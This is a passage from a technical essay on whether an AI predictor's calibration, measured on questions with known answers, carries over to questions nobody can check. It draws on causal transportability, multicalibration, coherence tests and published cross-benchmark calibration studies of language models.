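where ⊕ again means "one or the other but not both". On checkable questions S is 0, so the models are identical. On uncheckable questions they produce the same evidence and therefore the same scores, but every statement that is true in Model 1 is false in Model 2. If 80% of the checkable statements that score 0.8 are true, then so are 80% of the uncheckable ones in Model 1, but only 20% in Model 2.

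These equations describe forecasts, where the evidence comes before the truth. For questions about hidden causes, Model 2 also has to change how the evidence arises. In uncheckable cases, insincere negotiators would write the letters that sincere ones write in checkable cases, and sincere negotiators would write the letters that insincere ones write there. The owner would still see the same letters in the same proportions.

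Nobody would believe Model 2, but that is because of background knowledge, not the data. Milder versions are harder to dismiss. If being uncheckable reverses a random quarter of the answers, 65% of the uncheckable statements that score 0.8 are true, and this model fits the data just as well. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) make a similar point in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, where they write that if the setting can affect the label directly, the relation between inputs and label could be arbitrarily different in a setting the model hasn't seen.

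Data can refute some combinations of assumptions. Suppose a clue is present for 80% of true checkable statements and 20% of false ones, and the owner assumes that the same rates hold for uncheckable statements. The clue should then be present for between 20% and 80% of the uncheckable statements, whatever share of them is true. If only 10% have it, the assumption is false. If 26% have it, the data are consistent with the assumption, but also with many others.

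### Calibration in many groups at once

If a score of 0.7 means the same thing on checkable and uncheckable questions, it should also mean the same thing across different kinds of checkable question, which the owner can test. Wald and colleagues give the example of a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier is probably relying on something whose relationship to illness varies between hospitals.

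A classifier calibrated in every group is provably invariant, meaning that the truth rate at each score is the same in all the groups. Conversely, a single adjustment to an invariant classifier's scores can make it calibrated in every group without increasing its mean squared error in any of them. Invariance is the same condition required for reusing an old calibration curve, but applied across groups of checkable questions instead of between source and target.

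Earlier methods searched for stable predictors more directly. Invariant Risk Minimization, proposed in 2019, looks for a summary of the inputs for which the same predictor is best in every training group. This goal proved too hard to optimize, so the method uses a simpler penalty, but a predictor can satisfy that penalty while still relying on an unstable cue. Wald and colleagues show that requiring calibration in every group avoids this mistake in a standard test case, where a model classifies handwritten digits, each colored red or green, as low or high.

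Suppose that a digit's shape indicates the right answer 75% of the time in every group, while its color does so 90% of the time in one group and 80% in another. When shape and color agree, they are right 96% of the time in the first group and 92% in the second, so no single score for these cases is calibrated in both. A model that ignores color can give a score of 0.75 in both groups and be calibrated. That score stays calibrated in a third group where color is right only 10% of the time, but a score of 0.92 or 0.96 would be far too high when shape and color agree, because they are right in only 25% of those cases.

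Wald and colleagues consider linear models with normally distributed features, d of which have an unstable relation to the label. They prove that a classifier calibrated in more than 2d sufficiently varied groups must give those d features no weight, and that it will stay calibrated in new groups of the same family. The proof assumes that no variables are hidden and that the group has no direct effect on the label. The second assumption already excludes the selection node that the owner most wants to rule out.

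Wald and colleagues' experiments went beyond linear models. On a task of detecting tumors in tissue images, training for calibration in each hospital raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. The gain is large, but it is in accuracy rather than calibration, and they describe their theory more as a motivation for the method than as a full justification.

Without the linear model, calibration in several groups guarantees calibration only in populations that are linear combinations of those groups. These can include populations outside the range of the groups tested. Suppose a model is calibrated in one group where 20% of the questions rest on testimony and the rest on documents, and in another where 40% rest on testimony. If the groups differ in nothing else, the model must be calibrated on testimony and on documents separately, so it would also be calibrated in a population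 with only testimony. The model that gave 0.7 to both kinds of evidence appeared calibrated at one mix, and testing it on a second mix would have revealed the miscalibration.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states the general condition using density ratios, here taken over evidence and truth together. A successful test extends to any target whose density ratio is a weighted sum of the tested groups' ratios, and the weights may be negative.

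How the groups differ therefore matters more than how many there are. A model's owner could calibrate it on elections, rainfall, company earnings, court verdicts and fifty other topics without learning anything about cases where people expected never to be found out. If everyone in the checkable cases expected scrutiny, no weighting of those cases can represent cases where nobody did.

More useful groups would come from secrets that emerged unexpectedly, through a leaked diary or an archive that opened after a government fell. Raters could estimate how likely exposure had seemed at the time. If 70% of the statements that score 0.7 are true whether exposure had seemed 90% likely or 10% likely, that would be evidence that the score also holds for uncheckable cases, where exposure seemed close to impossible. This evidence would be stronger if the model's ability to rank statements changed between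 the groups, since otherwise the groups may simply be alike. If the share fell from 70% to 50% as exposure became less likely, the same score would mean different things in different groups.

### Fitting on one kind of question, testing on another

Several recent studies have run a version of this test on language models. Fedorova and colleagues fitted a correction to a model's confidence on one benchmark and applied it to another, for all twelve ordered pairs of four benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro have multiple-choice exam questions, while TriviaQA and PopQA ask for short factual answers. The numbers below are the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within topics, after a simple correction that uses only the confidence score.

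| Correction fitted on | Error on MMLU | Error on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uncorrected) | 0.106 | 0.274 |
| MMLU | 0.011 | 0.353 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.017 | 0.323 |
| TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.134 |
| PopQA | 0.322 | 0.041 |

On MMLU, a correction fitted on MMLU-Pro works almost as well as one fitted on MMLU itself, but one fitted on PopQA makes calibration three times worse than no correction, with a typical gap of about 57 percentage points. The likely reason is a difference in base rates. The model answers 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of those in PopQA, so a correction learned on PopQA pushes every score down. Fedorova and colleagues found that corrections based on written reasoning transferred better, but even these did slightly worse on MMLU than no correction when fitted on PopQA.

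Other results are also mixed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics to state calibrated confidence, and its calibration also improved on obscure factual questions, most of which it got wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) also found that gains from training on mathematics carried over to science and trivia questions, though noticeable miscalibration remained. These are the most encouraging cases because they suggest a model can learn something general about its own uncertainty.

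By contrast, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to read confidence from a model's internal states and got inconsistent results when it moved them between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), the best training method on trivia lost its advantage on biomedical questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used one benchmark to set confidence thresholds meant to limit errors on another. For two of its models, the threshold from MMLU was so strict that it rejected every answer on ARC, another multiple-choice benchmark.

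Transfer can also work in only one direction. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, improved calibration on a harder version of the set, while corrections fitted on the harder version generally made calibration worse on the original. Successful transfer from one set of questions to another therefore does not guarantee transfer in the reverse direction, let alone to a third kind of question.

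Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, came closer to the case of missing answers by using open problems, which have no answer key. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, to state that chance for each, and then to try. They removed the problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The average stated chance was 62%, and the model solved 9, or 10%.

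Its ranking was still useful. It solved 3 of the 8 problems it had given itself an 80% to 89% chance of solving, and 2 of the 42 it had given 50% to 59%. Across all 87 problems, a solved problem had a higher score than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The questions were about whether the model would succeed, not whether the conjectures are true, and letting it choose its problems probably favored those whose difficulty it underestimated. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat good ranking on a new kind of question as a sign that the probabilities are right.

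### Coherent probabilities

Some tests need no answers, so the owner can run them directly on the uncheckable questions. Probabilities must obey certain laws, and a model that breaks one must be wrong somewhere. *Latent Coherence*, an October 2026 study, tested seven language models on the law of total probability, which Scientist AI uses to average over latent statements.

In one of its items, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and some are careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. In separate conversations, the study asks for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers fit together:

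$$
0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307.
$$

The study measures inconsistency as the gap between the model's direct answer and the one implied by its other answers. The gap is in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of 50%. The study also computed the correct probabilities, so it can compare inconsistency with error.

| Model | Average inconsistency | Average error of the direct answer |
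|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The two most coherent models were consistent to within 2 percentage points on average, but their errors were three to four times as large as their inconsistencies. Part of that error comes from the test, because many items describe probabilities only in words, and a model can reasonably assign a different number to "usually" than the study did.

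When two answers are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong. Within each model, the average error on clearly inconsistent answers was between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error on consistent ones. Some of this difference follows from arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the answers disagreed strongly, the indirect one was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

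The study also used three wordings of some questions to separate stable contradictions from random variation. GLM and Gemini were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would help, but Gemini's tended to persist. The study detected no effect from longer reasoning.

A few items asked about interventions, such as how many batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. The models almost always answered consistently. DeepSeek and GLM each confused observation with intervention once, giving the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. DeepSeek answered 67% when its other answers implied 60.5%, so the mistake was visible without knowing the outcome.

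Passing a coherence test is much weaker evidence, because any probability distribution is coherent, including a wrong one. Suppose a model believes there is a 0.6 probability that the newspaper is careful, when the right figure is 0.258. It then gives the plant a probability of closing of

$$
0.6 \times 0.114 + 0.4 \times 0.374 = 0.218,
$$

and passes the test perfectly, although the correct probability is 0.307. In the same way, a predictor that believes Model 1 has coherent probabilities even if Model 2 is true. Coherence restricts how answers relate to one another, while calibration is a relation between answers and the world. A pass is even less informative for Scientist AI's Predictor, because its training penalizes inconsistency directly.

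#### Paraphrases and minimal pairs

Bengio and colleagues propose related tests of whether the Predictor interprets statements as its users intend. It should assign the same probability to a statement and to its paraphrases and translations. It should not rate both a statement and its contradiction as probable, or rate a statement as more probable than something that statement implies. The rewording results in *Latent Coherence* suggest current models would often fail the paraphrase test, at least by small amounts.

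Another test from Bengio and colleagues uses minimal pairs, two statements that differ in only one respect. For example, one could ask the Predictor for the probability that the minister intended to deceive parliament and the probability that a newspaper said so. If the two probabilities moved together regardless of the other evidence, the Predictor would seem to be treating what people say as true. They particularly want to try this on subjects where the training data contain many claims and few established facts.

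A Predictor that distinguishes the two statements could still be an evaluation simulator, because an investigator's likely verdict also stays the same under paraphrase and translation and differs from what a newspaper says. One could add a third statement, that an investigator with the complete file would conclude that the minister intended to deceive. If a skilled deceiver could have left a clean file, this statement should have a different probability from the statement that the minister intended to deceive. But nobody can say how different without knowing how often skilled deceivers leave clean files.

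### Evidence that carries no information

Researchers can also test how a model responds to evidence known to be useless. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 language models questions whose answers are nearly unpredictable, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search the web, or decline because no analysis could settle the question. Aggarwal counts declining as the right choice and giving a probability as "commitment".

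The models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they had a full panel of technical indicators. Their answers had a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by always saying 50% (lower is better). When they put the probability of a rise between 55% and 65%, the price rose only 35% of the time.

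In a separate experiment with 24 events, Aggarwal replaced numbers in the panel with figures from other dates. The models committed 37.6% of the time with the real panel, 38.3% when only the indicators were replaced, and 36.8% when every number was replaced. With a shorter panel, they committed 24.5% of the time. The models could not detect the substitution, so it was reasonable for them to treat the real and replaced numbers alike. But they were wrong to act on either, because even the real indicators hardly predict prices.

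The models could read the panels and could recognize an unpredictable question when asked to check. They correctly answered 99.9% of the questions that the panels settled, such as whether an indicator was above a given value. When Aggarwal told them to decide first whether the question was knowable, the rate at which they committed to an answer with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%.

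The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. In the experiment with false numbers, three models from one developer accounted for nearly all of the effect, while four models never committed and three almost always did. The questions are checkable in the sense used here, because the price is eventually known. They therefore test whether a model recognizes weak evidence, not whether it is calibrated on questions that no one will ever settle.

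The instruction matters most for the assumption that the model follows the same rule everywhere. If one paragraph can change a model's behavior this much, a good record applies only to the model with the same prompt, and an owner who changes the prompt for uncheckable questions can't rely on it. Checking the probabilities alone might not reveal the change, because the models' stated probabilities were on average 4.7 points from 50% with the bare question and only 7.7 points with the full panel.

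The owner can apply the same idea to questions without answers by changing a feature that should not matter. For example, the earlier model gave 0.7 to anything in official-sounding language, so rewriting a plain statement in that style, without adding facts, would raise its score from 0.2 to 0.7. This would expose the model's reliance on style even if nobody learned whether the statement was true. If the score stayed the same, the model would have passed for that feature only, and the owner would still have to think of other features to test.

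### A small sample of answers

The most direct test is to obtain some answers from the target after all. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this for systems that use one language model to grade another. Grades from a cheap model are plentiful, while reliable labels are expensive. They learn how the cheap grades relate to the reliable labels on one system's responses. Before applying that relation to another system, they obtain reliable labels for a small sample of its responses and test whether

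$$
\mathbb{E}^*\left[\,Y - f(\text{grade})\,\right] = 0,
$$

where f is the learned relation, which can also take features such as the length of the response into account. If the average error differs clearly from zero, they either learn a new relation or decline to report a value.

The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The relation carried over to three other systems but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, overestimating its quality by 0.31. The labels treated as reliable came from GPT-5, not people, so the test shows only agreement between two models.

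Scores can have an average error of zero without being calibrated, because scores that are too high can cancel out others that are too low. Testing each score separately avoids this but requires more answers. Suppose only 60% of the statements scored 0.7 are true. Using the usual 5% threshold, an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy requires about 170 answers at that score. With 25 answers the chance is roughly one in five, so passing the test would be only weak evidence of calibration.

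Landesberg and Narayan say their test turns an uncheckable assumption into one that data can refute. This is fair when reliable labels are expensive but obtainable, but not for uncheckable questions, which have no such labels.

However, extra work can make some seemingly uncheckable questions checkable. Suppose the owner picks 300 such questions at random and pays historians to investigate them, and the historians settle 60. The model's calibration on those 60 may differ from its calibration on the other 240, because whatever made the 60 possible to settle may also be related to their answers. But the owner can record how long each answer took to find. If statements with a score of 0.7 are true 70% of the time when the answer took a day and 55% when it took a year, there is little reason to trust a 0.7 on the questions the historians gave up on.

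## What can be done when the diagram does not license the transfer?

When a selection diagram fails the d-separation test, it means only that the model's owner can't justify carrying over one result from one source. Another source may supply what is missing, or a less precise answer may be enough. The examples and calculations in this section are illustrations, not published results, except where a paper is named as the source.

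### Combining sources

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, study effects that researchers cannot transport from any single population but can transport from several together. In their simplest example, a drug X affects a biomarker Z, which affects survival Y. Source a shares the target's mechanism for the biomarker but not necessarily its mechanism for survival, and in source b it is the other way round. Researchers can take one piece from each:

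$$
P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^{a}(z \mid do(x))\, P^{b}(y \mid do(z)).
$$

Neither source has to resemble the target as a whole. In a larger example with six variables, the formula combines one factor from each of two sources with two factors from observations of the target.

Bareinboim and Pearl give a complete algorithm for finding such formulas. It fails only if the same obstacle blocks the effect in every source. If one source isn't enough, adding others with the same selection diagram doesn't help, because a second source has to differ from the target in a different place than the first does.

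A later version of the algorithm handles sources where researchers can experiment on only some of the variables. Rabel and Runge believe there is a problem in the theorem behind its completeness, so if that version fails to find a formula, this may not prove that none exists.

The same approach works for truth rates. Suppose a warehouse burned down near a village decades ago, and the question is whether a certain villager had lung damage afterwards. No doctor examined the villagers, and they have all since died. The evidence, E, consists of weather reports and a list of the stored goods. Let Z be whether the smoke over the village reached a toxic level. Nobody measured this there, but people have measured it elsewhere.

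Source A is a study of factory workers that recorded their exposure to smoke and examined their lungs. It found lung damage in 90% of the workers exposed to toxic smoke and 20% of the others. Source B is a set of monitored fires, with smoke measurements but no health records. With similar weather and goods, the smoke reached a toxic level in 30% of them. Together they give

$$
P^*(Y=1 \mid e) = \sum_z P^{A}(Y=1 \mid z)\, P^{B}(z \mid e) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41.
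$$

If the model gave this statement a score of 0.7, the score was too high by 29 points.

The calculation assumes that lung damage is independent of the weather and the goods once we know whether the smoke was toxic. This would be false if the warehouse contained asbestos, which could harm people even in thin smoke. The calculation also assumes that no selection node points into smoke in the diagram comparing the monitored fires with the old one, and that none points into lung damage in the diagram comparing the workers with the villagers. This last assumption is doubtful, because people with bad lungs often leave factory work. If 30% of unexposed villagers had lung damage, the answer would be 0.48.

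With two sources, we can also test each step separately. In the earlier treaty forecast, separate records for intentions and actions would have shown the two errors that cancelled each other out.

Each link in the chain requires another set of data and another assumption. Someone must also have settled the final question in some set of cases. Doctors have examined many lungs, but private motives are harder to check. An investigator may be able to establish that a negotiator received a secret payment, but can't turn this into a probability of insincerity without other cases where both the payment and the insincerity became known.

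### Asking a weaker question

An owner who only wants to know which accusations to investigate first needs a ranking rather than probabilities. Suppose again that a clue is present for 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. Statements with the clue are then more likely to be true than statements without it, whatever the base rate. The ranking stays the same even if the 80% and 20% change, as long as the clue remains more common among true statements than false ones. That assumption is much weaker than assuming equal truth rates.

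The clue does not justify comparing statements from groups with different base rates. In a group where 10% of the statements are true, a statement with the clue has a 31% chance of being true. In a group where 70% are true, a statement without the clue has a 37% chance, so ranking by the clue would put the less likely statement first.

The owner also can't tell from a ranking how many accusations are worth investigating. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested on open conjectures ranked them usefully but greatly overestimated how many it would solve.

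Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above some threshold. In Höltgen's umbrella example the threshold is 0.25. If the truth causes the clue and b is the base rate, then

$$
P^*(Y=1 \mid \text{clue}) = \frac{0.8b}{0.8b + 0.2(1-b)} > 0.25 \quad \text{whenever} \quad b > \tfrac{1}{13}.
$$

An owner who is sure that at least 8% of the uncheckable statements are true can therefore act on the clue without knowing the base rate more precisely. But the 8% minimum is a claim about uncheckable questions, so the owner has to defend it with background knowledge. If the base rate might be 5%, the owner cannot answer the threshold question either.

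### Accepting a range

Suppose 100 uncheckable statements each score 0.7. Ninety of them rest on kinds of evidence that also occur among the checkable questions, where 72% of such statements are true. The other ten rest on private diaries, which no checkable question has. Support overlap fails, so there is no transport formula for all 100. But the number of true diary statements must be between zero and ten, so between 64.8% and 74.8% of the 100 are true. If half of the statements rested on diaries, the range would be 36% to 86%.

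Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, extend this kind of reasoning to any selection diagram. They search all the causal models that fit both the source data and the diagram for the largest and smallest values of the target quantity. These values are its upper and lower bounds.

The search is manageable because variables with a few possible values can respond to their causes in only a few ways. If X and Y are both yes-or-no variables and X affects Y, then Y is either always yes, always no, the same as X or the opposite of X. A model needs only the distribution of X and the share of each response type. Where there is no selection node, these shares must be the same in source and target. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tight, meaning that no method can get a better one from the same data and diagram. They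 use neural networks for problems with too many variables to list the types.

In one of their simulations, ten measured causes and one hidden cause determine an outcome. A cue follows the hidden cause closely in both source populations, but a selection node points into the cue, so it may not do so in the target. They compare three classifiers:

| The classifier uses | Error in the two sources | Error in the worst compatible target |
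|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the cue | 1% and 4% | 90% |
| The ten causes only | 20% and 20% | about 20% |
| An effect of the outcome | 3% and 5% | about 5% |

The classifier with the best record has by far the worst guarantee. The classifier that uses an effect of the outcome has the best guarantee because, according to the diagram, all the populations share the mechanism behind that effect. These guarantees are for error rates, but the method can bound any average over the target population, including the average gap between truth and score.

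Jalaldoust and colleagues also ran tests on the colored digits that Wald and colleagues used. If the link between color and label can change in any way, an ordinary classifier could be wrong 95% of the time and one trained with Invariant Risk Minimization 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own training method repeatedly finds the worst compatible target and retrains the classifier on it. Its worst-case error was about 25%, the best possible. They note that the comparison is uneven because only their method was given the selection diagram.

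These bounds depend on the diagram as much as a transport formula does. More source data lets us estimate the bounds more precisely but doesn't bring them closer together. A selection diagram records only which mechanisms may differ, not by how much, so if a selection node points into the truth, the truth rate for a given body of evidence can be anything from 0 to 1.

An owner can narrow that range only by assuming a limit on how much checkable and uncheckable statements differ. Suppose that 80% of checkable statements with a certain score are true, and that being uncheckable changes whether a statement is true in at most one case in ten. Then between 70% and 90% of uncheckable statements with that score are true. The one-in-ten limit is a judgment, but critics can see it and try other values.

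### When the graph is only partly known

Data often fit several causal graphs equally well. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) studies when researchers can calculate an effect if they know which graphs fit the data but not which one is correct.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use the same kind of partial knowledge to choose between interventions. They keep every intervention that might be best under at least one graph in the class and discard the rest. In a simulated problem with ten variables, this reduced 19,683 options to 54. They measure the benefit by regret, the total amount an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. Over 50,000 rounds, average regret with one standard learning method fell from about 4,930 to 31.

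Both papers deal with a single population when the graph is uncertain. Park and Lee cover transport elsewhere in their paper, but there they assume the selection diagram is known. They use experiments from other populations to bound the average result of each option in the target population. If no source helps, the bounds for an option are 0 and 1.

In one example with six options, the agent can infer from the sources that one option has an average result of at least 0.83 and that two others can reach at most 0.79 and 0.80, so it can reject those two without trying them. It then learns about the remaining four by trying them, and Park and Lee prove that if the bounds are valid, its expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. On uncheckable questions, the agent can still reject options by their bounds, because this happens before any trial, but it loses the regret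 guarantee, which requires seeing the result of each trial.

An owner who is unsure which graph is correct can work out the answer under each plausible graph and keep the whole range. In the earlier example, a statement with the clue was true 80% of the time if the clue caused the outcome and 31% of the time if the outcome caused the clue. Both figures are above the umbrella threshold of 0.25, so the owner can decide about the umbrella without knowing the causal direction. With a threshold of 0.5, the decision would depend on the direction. This approach assumes that the correct graph is among those considered, and adding a graph can widen the range but never narrow it.

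### Questions about different kinds of thing

A selection diagram requires the source and target to have the same variables, but election results and private motives seem to have little in common. The theory of causal abstraction relates causal models with different variables. It maps each state of a detailed model to a state of a coarser one. The map is a valid abstraction if intervening in the detailed model and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. In many versions, each coarse variable summarizes a separate group of detailed variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that many of these versions are special cases of one general definition.

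In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) apply causal abstraction to transport. Their method still requires the source and target to have the same variables, graph and possible interventions, and to differ only in certain known mechanisms. They look for one map that turns all the source's results into the target's, rather than a separate formula for each effect. If an exact map exists, every effect transports at once. If not, they use the best approximate map and calculate how far off it could be.

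Felekis and colleagues can compute a range for each effect, even without any data from the target. The range is guaranteed to contain the true value if the target differs from the source by no more than a stated amount. They develop the calculations for linear equations with added noise, which do not suit true-or-false answers. In three simulated problems and one real data set, on tree cover and oxygen in streams, the ranges contained the true value when the stated amount was as large as the actual difference. However, Felekis and colleagues count a range as informative if it is less than ten times as wide as the typical value of the effect. For a truth rate of 0.7, that would allow a range almost seven units wide, although the rate must be between 0 and 1.

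The general theory could help when an uncheckable statement summarizes many checkable ones. For example, whether a company could pay its debts in a given month depends on hundreds of payments, and a model may have a good record on individual payments. But calibration on individual payments isn't enough. If two payments each have a 0.5 probability of being missed, the probability that the company missed both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the two are related.

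Abstraction helps much less with elections and motives. It relates two descriptions of the same system, and a negotiator's sincerity is neither a summary nor a detail of election results. To connect the two, the owner would have to name a mechanism they share, such as how the model weighs conflicting testimony, and assume that this mechanism works equally well on both.

### Abstaining, and choosing what to measure

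The owner can also decline to use the model's probability. If they set aside the ten statements that rest on diaries, the other ninety have a truth rate of 72%, with no need for a range. But the ten questions remain unanswered, and someone may still have to act on them. A guardrail that blocks a medical answer whenever it abstains will sometimes withhold advice a patient needed.

To abstain, the owner must still recognize which questions to set aside, and the model's confidence is a poor guide. Accepting only answers with scores above 0.9 makes sense only if that score corresponds to the same accuracy on uncheckable questions as on checkable ones, which is in doubt. A rule based on the topic or the type of evidence is safer, but it works only if the owner has thought of the features that matter.

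A failed transfer can also show what to measure next. The owner can trace the open paths from the selection node to the truth and look for a variable that would block them. In the earlier coroner example, this variable was whether a relative had phoned with a suspicion. If the selection node points directly into the truth, as in the audited contracts example, the owner needs some answers from the target itself.

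When several measurements are possible, a rough calculation can show which would help most. In the warehouse example, suppose the probability of toxic smoke could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the rate of lung damage among unexposed villagers anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. Varying one at a time while keeping the other at its original value gives

| Uncertain quantity | Probability of lung damage | Width of the range |
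|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxic smoke | 0.27 to 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Damage rate without exposure | 0.34 to 0.48 | 0.14 |

Testing the village soil for residue would therefore be more useful than another study of unexposed people. If the test showed whether the smoke had reached a toxic level, the probability would become 0.9 or 0.2, and it would no longer matter whether the old fire behaved like the monitored ones. The owner would still have to assume that smoke affected the villagers as it did the workers.
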